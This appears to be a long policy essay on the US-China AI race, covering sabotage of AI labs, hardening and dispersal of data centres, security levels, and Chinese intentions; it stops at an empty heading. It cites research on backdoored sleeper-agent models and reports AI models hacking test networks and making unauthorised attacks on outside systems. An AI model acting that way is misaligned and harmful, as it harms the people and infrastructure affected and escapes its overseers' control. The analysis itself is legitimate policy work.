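A saboteur can do harm even if the training run finishes on time. A government that wants to use a superintelligent system for military planning has to trust it, and a suspected intrusion gives it reason not to. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a particular cue appeared and misbehave when it did. Standard safety training failed to remove the bad behaviour. A lab that suspects tampering therefore cannot clear a model just by watching it behave well in ordinary tests.

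The lab would have to choose between using a system that might serve an enemy and spending months on checks or retraining. Even a false rumour of tampering could cause some delay, though the Americans would presumably learn to ignore rumours. A leader in a hurry might skip the checks. The sabotage would then fail to slow the race and would make an accident more likely, which China would also have reason to fear.

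This kind of doubt is a better deterrent than a short delay, because more computing power does not remove it. But it does not guarantee that the United States would stop. An administration that believed China was close behind might decide that a slightly suspect model was better than losing.

### How AI has changed hacking

Most research on cyber escalation describes attacks that people plan and carry out. AI systems can now do much of this work themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By December two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network called Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

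AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test network with a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

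| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A real AI lab would be harder to attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested that model on real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" category. Still, the results make it hard to argue that China would lack the skilled people for a long campaign, when a model can do days of expert work for less than the price of a plane ticket.

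British officials think AI currently favours the attacker. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A defender has to keep a company running while a model changes its systems, so it has less room than an attacker to let the model try things and fail. In November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none used a new kind of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

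AI helps defenders too. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that AI was helping to find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the makers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), still lists the future balance between attack and defence among the questions that AI developers need to help settle.

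The balance between the United States and China may differ from the balance between attackers and defenders in general, because the country with the best AI can search its own labs for weaknesses before a rival has a model good enough to find them. If China's hacking models trail by six months, American labs have about six months to repair the weaknesses that the newest American model finds. This gives a dominance bid a real advantage only if the labs make the repairs, and some weaknesses lie with power companies and suppliers that the labs do not control. Upgrading security at the labs is a separate and slower task.

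### Misattribution and AI systems acting without orders

Because covert sabotage is hard to trace, the blame can fall on the wrong country. Russia could attack an American lab in a way that pointed to China. The lab could also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage. Suppose a lab has 20 serious unexplained failures in a year and an enemy caused one of them. If its investigators recognise sabotage 90% of the time and wrongly suspect it in 10% of innocent failures, they will raise about 2.8 alarms on average, of which 1.9, or about two-thirds, will be false. In a tense race, officials might act on an alarm without waiting for better evidence.

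An AI system might also attack without anyone ordering it to. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. If an American system did this to a Chinese power company, Beijing would see an American attack and might not believe it was unintended.

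American and Chinese security experts addressed this danger in September 2026, in proposals from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. They warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyberattack, one government could have only minutes to judge whether the other government had ordered it. The American author, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

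Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University described how an exchange could get out of control. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. He proposed a military hotline on which a government could say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

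Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, though official talks on AI have touched on similar ideas. The existing hotline has a poor record. Chinese officials did not answer American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explained that no one in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days.

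Fear of escalation does not prevent a crisis that begins this way, because it restrains only governments that know they are taking a risk. It may still restrain governments once the crisis has begun. But even with a hotline, Beijing could refuse to believe a truthful American denial, since a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too.

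## Can AI computing be hardened or dispersed until sabotage fails?

Even a rival willing to risk war gains little by attacking a project it cannot damage. Strategists use the term "deterrence by denial" for discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists the main methods: intercepting attacks, hiding targets, strengthening them, and keeping enough spare capacity to survive a loss. These defences would already be in place, so China would not have to guess whether Washington was bluffing, as it would with a threat to retaliate. But the defender pays most of the cost at the start, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected.

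### What the Harris brothers found and proposed

Among dominance advocates, Harris and Harris make the most detailed case for denial. They interviewed about a hundred people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, AI researchers, and executives of companies that design and build data centres. In November 2024 the brothers toured a large data centre with former soldiers and intelligence professionals, who looked for ways to disable it.

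One of the soldiers thought he could destroy a key component for under $20,000. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take six months to a year. The brothers valued the site at about $2 billion and said that simple, cheap additions would block the easiest versions of the attack. They removed the details from the published study, so outsiders cannot check the soldier's estimate, which covers only one site. But even if the attack cost a hundred times as much, $2 million would be trivial for the Chinese government.

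Besides new data centres, the brothers want parts from America or its allies and much stricter vetting of staff. They also plan to disrupt rival projects abroad. Mueller's definition of denial also covers this, since it weakens an enemy before it can attack, but Mueller warns that such action could set off a major war.

Harris and Harris want to make attacks difficult enough that the United States could trace any that succeeded and credibly threaten to retaliate. They do not expect to stop every attack, so their plan still relies partly on China's fear of retaliation.

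### Burying data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that putting a large AI data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars. Recent figures suggest the cost estimate is reasonable for the very largest sites but far too high for smaller ones.

An ordinary 400-megawatt data centre in America costs about $4 billion to build, excluding the computers, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* IFP's *Special Compute Zones* projects that a single training cluster will need as much as 5 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear power plants. At the same $10 million per megawatt, an ordinary building for it would cost about $50 billion. If burial multiplied the cost by three to five, as Hendrycks and colleagues expected it to multiply the time, the building would cost $150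 billion to $250 billion, still excluding the computers, compared with $12 billion to $20 billion for a 400-megawatt site.

The United States could find that much money. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing this year. The delay is a more serious obstacle. Harris and Harris say that an ordinary data centre can take well over a year to build. If the usual time is 18 months, an underground site begun in January 2027 would open between mid-2031 and mid-2034. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence may well arrive before 2030. Waiting for a bunker would delay a country by far more than the six months that Delaney required of successful sabotage.

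Burying a data centre would protect its chips from drones and most conventional missiles, but not everything the chips depend on. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that AI data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which has to escape at the surface, and the power usually arrives there too. An attacker could shut the site down by wrecking its cooling towers or transformers, without touching the chips. Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow is a poor guide to what is possible for data centres, because centrifuges use very little power by comparison.

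### Air defences, spare parts and local power

The United States was already planning a national missile shield, the Golden Dome, when Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres. President Trump put its cost at about $175 billion when he announced its design in May 2025. A shield against long-range missiles would not stop a small drone launched from a lorry a mile away. Stopping such drones requires guns, jammers or interceptors at each site, and American law generally forbids private companies to jam drones or shoot them down.

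Air defence can also cost more than the attack it stops. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and an Iranian-style attack drone a few tens of thousands of dollars, so an attacker can afford to send more drones than the defender has interceptors. Guns and jammers are cheaper than interceptors and improve the defender's odds, but the company or the government would need them at every site worth attacking.

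Spare equipment is probably better value. If spare transformers and cooling units for a $2 billion site cost $100 million and cut a six-month outage to two weeks, the owner would remove most of the benefit of an attack for 5% of the site's value. Spares help whether the damage comes from a missile, a hired criminal or an accidental fire.

Critical parts are hard to get. Harris and Harris found that many were on back-order for years and that Chinese companies made a large share of them. They warned that China could quietly slow its deliveries to American labs and let everyone blame high demand. Other buyers also want the same equipment, and in 2025 Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 gigawatts of power by 2028.

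A developer could avoid relying on long power lines by generating its own electricity. Harris and Harris say a large gas plant takes five to seven years to set up, but this could fall to just over two if the government removed delays over permits and parts. They think a single site could have 3 to 5 gigawatts of gas turbines, though manufacturers had already sold out. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* finds supply problems in equipment for the grid, for on-site generation and for temporary power, so a developer cannot escape the shortage by leaving the grid. A gas-fired site also needs a pipeline, which a saboteur can cut.

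### Hackers and insiders

In 2024 a RAND team led by Sella Nevo proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting AI systems against hacking, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups and disloyal staff |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
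| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those agencies |

A project that could give America lasting dominance would be a top priority for Chinese intelligence, so it would need SL5. An expert who works with the leading labs told Harris and Harris in early 2025 that even SL4 would take 18 months to two years and a massive investment. He expected SL5 to require entirely new buildings. A former Mossad hacker said that people who had read the RAND study and understood cybersecurity still underestimated how hard SL5 would be.

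Work on SL5, the highest level, has since moved forward. The SL5 Task Force brings together AI labs, chip suppliers and national security officials. Its co-leader, Lisa Thiergart, said in a May 2025 talk that the group wanted American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, put the SL5 work and a RAND standard for SL3 on the programme of a July workshop.

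Writing a security standard is much quicker than building data centres that meet it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* judged that planned data centres were not on track to resist advanced state attackers, and that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start. The government has mainly encouraged fast construction. Its July 2025 action plan declared building data centres a national security imperative, as American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recounts.

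A narrower kind of SL5 site may be possible sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings for running trained AI models. Each site would divide its system into isolated parts and use data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. RAND thinks developers could build such sites today with proven technology if they accepted fixed software, few outside connections and restricted physical access.

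Those limits would suit a finished model that helps with military planning. They would cripple research, in which engineers constantly change the software, and would do even more harm during an intelligence recursion, when AI systems would be rewriting it themselves. A site of this kind could protect a superintelligence once the United States had one, but a rival would attack the research leading up to it.

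The RAND levels also had a different purpose at first. Harris and Harris complain that they addressed the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), not attacks meant to disable computers. Later work is broader. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme against theft, malicious modification and sabotage. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, also covers physical attacks, insiders and the supply chain.

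Abecassis expected a lab to fall back on saved copies after an attack. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that existing standards do not do enough to keep such copies intact or control who can reach them. It also notes that stopping to contain an intrusion wastes expensive computing time, which gives a lab in a hurry a reason not to stop.

Insiders are harder to guard against than software flaws. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half the researchers at the leading American labs were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. Intelligence professionals told them that the Chinese government pressures such people through relatives in China. The brothers propose investigating employees' families and travel, monitoring employees' communications and inspecting their phones. They accept that the project would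 move more slowly and lose some talented people, and they suggest expanding an existing scheme that clears foreign scientists to work at national laboratories.

If these measures slowed research by 20% for two years, the project would lose nearly five months, which is most of a six-month lead the measures were meant to protect from China.

### Domestic parts and chips

A saboteur can also tamper with equipment before it reaches the site. Harris and Harris report that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors. They worry most about a small chip called a baseboard management controller, which monitors a server's temperature and power and keeps running when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of them. Whoever controls this chip can interfere with a server at a level below its operating system,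 where ordinary security software may not detect it.

The brothers suggest that the government guarantee purchases of an American replacement. They expect moving the supply chain to America or its allies to take years. A former intelligence official told them that the only sure defence was to control every component from the mine to the final assembly. A project could not meet that standard in time for a race that might end this decade, so it would have to replace the most dangerous parts first and accept some risk from the rest.

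The AI chips themselves may be less of an obstacle than the brothers suggest. They estimate that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, could produce the equivalent of 11.5 million Nvidia H100 chips a year at its Arizona factory. The bottleneck is packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, which TSMC does almost entirely in Taiwan. Another company, Amkor, will not have its Arizona packaging plant ready until 2028.

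But a bid for dominance needs fewer chips than the whole industry does. By the brothers' figures for power use, a 5-gigawatt site would hold just under three million H100s. They put Intel's packaging capacity, much of it in North America, at more than 3.5 million chips a year. If the government reserved all of it, Intel could package the chips for the site in about ten months. The project would still need memory chips, for which American companies rely heavily on South Korea.

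Domestic production would be most valuable during a war over Taiwan, when sabotage is also most likely. It matters less if superintelligence arrives soon. Harris and Harris thought America might already have enough chips to build it by early 2027, and a project that relied on those would run on chips and servers that had passed through the supply chain they distrust.

### Spreading training over many sites

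A developer can use several sites instead of protecting one large one. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across more than one data centre, and Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it was linking AI sites in Georgia and Wisconsin. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* notes that training depends far less on location than other AI work does, so developers have some freedom to put the sites far apart.

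Dispersal could start with sites companies are building anyway. The Carnegie Endowment found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American industry already make it hard to attack. Delaney thinks AI computing is very centralised. Both could be right, because an industry can be widely spread while its leading project depends on one or two sites.

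If a six-month training run were divided equally among ten sites and an attacker destroyed one, the other nine could finish the run about 20 days late, provided the software could work without the lost machines. To cause a serious delay, the attacker might have to destroy at least six. If it fired at all ten, with a 60% chance of destroying each, it would have about a 63% chance of destroying six or more, close to its 60% chance against a single site. Dispersal does little to make a large attack fail, but it helps because a rival would have to bomb ten places in America instead of one, and the United States would be much more likely to treat that as the start of a war.

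Dispersing AI computing across distant sites requires a great deal of fibre-optic cable to link them and can slow training. Former hackers told Harris and Harris that even private fibre lines between data centres were highly vulnerable. Each extra site also needs power and local consent, and Brookings reports that some American counties have already suspended data centre construction. IAPS warns that companies that go abroad to avoid these obstacles may end up in places that are easier to attack.

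Dispersal gives little protection against hacking, because the sites would be working on the same training run with the same software. A corrupted update could reach all ten sites in minutes.

### Could a smaller project hide?

All these costs would fall if training needed less computing. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, gives the example of an older model that may have cost about $43,000 to train. An equivalent model now costs about $73 to train.

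A rough calculation shows how small a project could become. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms let a lab train a leading model with 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a lab might get 40% of that. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, it would need

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips

By the Harris brothers' figures, these would draw about 56 megawatts, roughly a ninetieth of the 5-gigawatt cluster. At ChinaTalk's rate, the building would cost about $560 million. Even if burying it made it five times as expensive, it would cost about $2.8 billion, a tiny fraction of what Hendrycks and colleagues expected. A site of that size could be one ordinary data centre among hundreds, so China might not know which to attack.

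But a training run is only part of a bid for dominance. Labs also use computing for experiments, and an intelligence recursion could involve millions of AIs doing research at once, which would take far more than 32,000 chips. The United States might hide the training of a single model but struggle to hide the recursion that is supposed to give it a lasting lead. Cheaper training would also make it easier for China to keep up, or to hide a project of its own.

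### How hardening changes a rival's choices

In the earlier example, covert sabotage had a 20% chance of preventing domination. If excellent security cut this to 2%, a rival that put its chance of being dominated (q) at 50% would expect to gain 0.5 × 0.02 × 100 = 1 from covert sabotage, against an expected loss of 3 from the risk of war. Even a rival certain of being dominated would expect to gain only 2, so covert sabotage would never be worthwhile.

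A missile strike would still be worthwhile for any rival with q above 0.75, and that rival would no longer have hacking as a safer alternative. This is why Delaney advises supporters of MAIM to forgo SL5.

An advocate who wants to rule out both attacks has to add physical protection, but it need not be perfect. If a rival is certain it will be dominated, a missile strike with a 60% chance of success stops being worthwhile once protection cuts that chance below 45%. Spare transformers, local air defences and a few extra sites might achieve that without a bunker. Dispersal would also make the strike less attractive by raising the risk of war.

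The result for covert sabotage is more fragile, because a low chance of success does little to discourage an attack that risks little. If China thought it could reduce the chance that a hacking operation led to war from 2% to 1%, the expected loss would halve to 1.5. Hacking would then be worthwhile again for a rival with q above 0.75, though missiles would still offer it more. AI systems that can attack a network for a few hundred dollars make repeated attempts cheaper, but don't by themselves lower the risk of war.

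### The danger while the defences are going up

Critics of hardening say it would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja, for example, think a government that fortified its AI projects and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions.

A rival that sees a government building a bunker knows it will soon lose the ability to attack. For a rival with q at 0.8, a missile strike now would be worth 48 − 45 = 3 on the earlier numbers. But the rival expects better intelligence within a year, which is equally likely to raise q to 1 or lower it to 0.6. If it waits, it can strike if q rises, for a net gain of 15, and hold back if q falls. Waiting is worth 7.5 on average, so the rival waits, and half the time it never attacks.

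Now suppose that a bunker will open within the year and cut the chance of a successful strike to 20%. After that, no strike will be worthwhile, even for a rival certain that it will be dominated, so waiting has no value. The bunker would deter later attacks, but the prospect of it gives the rival a reason to strike now, even though the rival fears American AI no more than before.

The superpowers faced a similar problem with missile defence. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building defences around Moscow, and the United States planned its own. A working shield might have let its owner launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, so the other side could have been tempted to strike before the shield was finished. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended areas, later reduced to one.

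But neither superpower attacked the other's unfinished defences. The United States responded mainly by putting several warheads on each missile to overwhelm Soviet defences. This history suggests that China would look for stronger ways to attack, such as improved hacking or more missiles, rather than attack at once. The comparison may be too reassuring, though. Those defences worked poorly and neither country was close to losing its ability to strike back, whereas a good bunker might put an AI project out of reach within a few years.

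Some protections are much less alarming than others. Mueller notes that most ways of protecting an AI industry provide little offensive power, and that many measures to make it more resilient threaten nobody. Every company has reason to keep out criminals and stock spare transformers, but a secret laboratory inside a mountain is harder to explain as ordinary security. China also has less reason to attack a half-built defence while it still thinks superintelligence is remote. This supports the Harris brothers' advice to start immediately, though China may already be worried.

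### RAND's proposal for resilience without a race

The United States could protect its AI industry without trying to dominate anyone. Frelinger and Mueller call their version of this approach AGI Rideout. In nuclear strategy, a force rides out an attack if it survives and can still fight back. Missile submarines helped stabilise the Cold War because a government that knows its submarines will survive does not have to fire first in a crisis.

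Frelinger and Mueller want the American AI industry to be resilient enough for progress to continue after an attack. They would also develop ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. They intend the strategy to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave American leaders as many options as possible, not to win the race or slow it. If it worked, coming second would be less catastrophic, which would weaken the main reason for seeking dominance.

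A country preparing to withstand disruption would take many of the same measures as one bidding for dominance, so Chinese intelligence would have to work out which strategy the United States was following. It might be able to tell from what the United States protected first. A country preparing for disruption would strengthen its power grid and many companies' data centres, whereas a country bidding for dominance would put its best defences around one secret project. A suspicious government might still assume that the broader protection was cover for a bid for dominance.

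Supporters of MAIM would also object that if both countries made their AI industries very hard to sabotage, neither could stop the other from starting a reckless intelligence recursion. They would add that resilience offers little protection against a superintelligence that escapes control. Mazarr comes closer to meeting this objection because he combines resilience with mutual restraint, but that restraint would depend on agreement between the two governments, with little threat of sabotage to enforce it.

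## Is China racing for superintelligence whatever the United States does?

Restraint works only if both countries practise it, and dominance advocates doubt that China would. Harris and Harris argue that China is racing in any case. In 2024 Jacob Helberg, a member of the congressional commission that proposed an AI Manhattan Project, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, strongly disagrees, and titled his chapter on the subject "The most dangerous fiction". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

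People who say China is racing may mean that it wants to lead the world in AI, that it is trying to build superintelligence, or that it would continue even if the United States stopped. There is strong evidence that China wants to lead, mixed evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence, and very little evidence that it would continue if the United States stopped. Advocates who say American restraint would achieve nothing are relying on that last claim.

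### Plans, money and chips

In 2017 the Chinese government set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping urged the Communist Party's Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI (translated in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*). The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous one, and has a full chapter on computing power, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The government also wants AI in use across 90% of the economy by 2030.

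China's spending on AI is less impressive. Beijing launched an $8.4 billion AI fund in January 2025, according to WMAL (2025), a Washington radio station summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for this year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The fund is about 1.3% of that, though it leaves out what Chinese companies and local governments spend. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years, or roughly $17 billion a year. The four American companies average more than $160 billion each. If Chinese leaders believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the rest, they would probably be spending much more.

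But Chinese developers may not be able to buy the chips they want. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the American ban on selling advanced chips to China. In his June 2024 manifesto, *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that China could get round the ban with its own chips. It could already make 7-nanometre chips, and he estimated that Huawei's gave perhaps a third to a half of the performance per dollar of equivalent Nvidia chips, a gap that a determined government could cover by spending more. He left open how many such chips China could produce.

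The shortage remained two years later. In Hongqi Wengao's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in a party theory journal, Yang Jianlei admitted that China still depended on foreign suppliers for high-end training chips. VandeHei thinks Huawei is far behind Nvidia despite state help. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, which has eased the shortage at times.

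Aschenbrenner was more accurate about electricity. He noted that China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and he expected China to be able to build the largest training sites faster. BloombergNEF, a research firm that VandeHei cites, now estimates that China will add almost six times as much capacity as the United States over the next five years. So China could power an enormous training cluster sooner than the United States could, if it had enough chips to fill one.

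### Do Chinese plans aim at superintelligence?

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case that China's government wants AGI. It starts with the 2017 plan, which called for research on "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of general AI. In 2020 two ministries and the Beijing city government backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city promised to explore new paths towards it. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The foundation concludes that AGI, once a distant hope, is now an explicit policy goal.

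The newsletter High Capacity draws the opposite conclusion from some of the same documents. It notes that the 2017 plan mentions general AI once, in passing, and that the AI+ plan focuses on applications.

Part of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI in the Silicon Valley sense, or merely general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can do many jobs. The Jamestown Foundation's evidence includes a 2023 contest in Inner Mongolia for applications of "general AI", which drew more than 120 companies. They were presumably showing useful products, not machines that could match a human at everything. Better evidence is that the Politburo told officials in April 2023 to attach importance to developing general AI, but the published summary did not define the term. The AI+ milestones mostly concern adoption, and China could bring AI into 90%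 of its economy without building a superintelligence.

*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, September 2025) called the story of a race powerful but misleading. It reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and that the top leaders had not made it a national target. Many Chinese scientists also doubt that language models will lead to AGI. Hannas, Chang and colleagues collected their objections in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025). These scientists may still want general AI and be looking for another way to build it. Delaney raises the possibility that an American language model will reach superintelligence while they are working on new designs, and take them by surprise.

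Beijing's interest in adoption does not settle the question either, because developers in Wuhan see wide adoption as a way to build AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that they hope AI systems fed with data from all parts of city life will help general AI to emerge, and that the improved systems will then run the city better. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* similarly warns that the usual contrast between America pursuing the frontier and China pursuing adoption is real but hides more basic questions about both countries.

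Still, most of what Beijing is paying for has obvious uses even if AI stays well short of superintelligence. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expected Chinese planners to invest heavily in robots, including humanoid ones. VandeHei links the interest in robots to China's shrinking, ageing population. More than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China.

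### What Chinese leaders say in public

In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo, according to Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026). He also spoke of "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University collection of specialists' reactions, Rebecca Arcesati called this his first known mention of that risk specifically in connection with AI. She was not sure he meant the same thing as Western safety researchers, because Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control and reliance on domestic technology.

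Other officials have sounded more worried about human enemies. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political and ideological security. He named Claude and GPT as models that could help hackers find and exploit weaknesses. The same week, China rejected American warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

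Two months later *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human wishes and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considered this the strongest language on the danger to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* did not call for AI development to slow down, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

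None of these statements commits China to building superintelligence, but a government with a secret programme would be unlikely to announce it. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing, but they note that they are judging its public behaviour. They also do not see the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, give away many of their best models. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads Xi's continued support for this as a bid to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. That is competition for customers, and Chinese companies would have to stop publishing their best work if China wanted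 a secret monopoly on superintelligence. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict access to some models. If it did, the case that China is racing for superintelligence would be a little stronger, though fear of leaks or misuse could explain the change just as well.

### What Chinese companies want

The clearest statements of ambition come from companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that AGI now appeared inevitable and that AI would then become superintelligence. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* described Alibaba as the first established Chinese technology giant to explicitly invoke both ideas. Brookings names Wu and DeepSeek's Liang as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than the American industry does and competes more on efficiency, adoption and use in machines.

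The exceptions are becoming more common. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu held in Beijing in January 2026, where leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke. By November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs, who collected these remarks, has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

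Executives have commercial reasons to talk this way. Wu was speaking at a conference for Alibaba's cloud business, which earns more if customers expect ever more powerful AI. American executives have the same reasons, but few people conclude that OpenAI isn't trying to build superintelligence. Zhipu's plan is stronger evidence than a speech, because a model that trains itself would be a step towards an intelligence recursion. The claim that Americans invented the whole race is harder to defend now than it was in early 2025.

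Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the American technology industry, which stands to gain from one. This is a reason to check the industry's claims but not evidence that they are false. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes that China is racing for lasting geopolitical dominance, and the ambitions of Zhipu and Alibaba do not show that the Chinese state wants such dominance.

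### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates published in 2026 disagree on whether Chinese models are catching up with American ones. At the January summit Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said that the gap "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models were 6% behind in performance by June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3%.

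Estimates in months look less favourable to China. In September, most of the experts VandeHei spoke to thought China's best models were about six months behind, though he warned that nobody can measure this reliably. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could grow to nine months.

Both kinds of estimate could be right, because the percentage gap in test scores can shrink while the lag in months stays the same. If the best American score on a test rises by one point a month, a Chinese model six months behind trails by six points. If progress then slows to half a point a month as scores approach the maximum, the same six-month lag becomes a gap of three points.

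Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world shortly after its release in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the AP that the gap between the two countries' models was "narrow and fragile".

Some of China's progress may depend on American models. The US government has accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", which is training a model on a rival's answers to imitate the rival. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs. If the accusation is right, the six-month gap partly measures how long it takes to copy an American model, and is a weaker guide to how fast Chinese labs could advance without one.

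### Would China carry on if the United States stopped?

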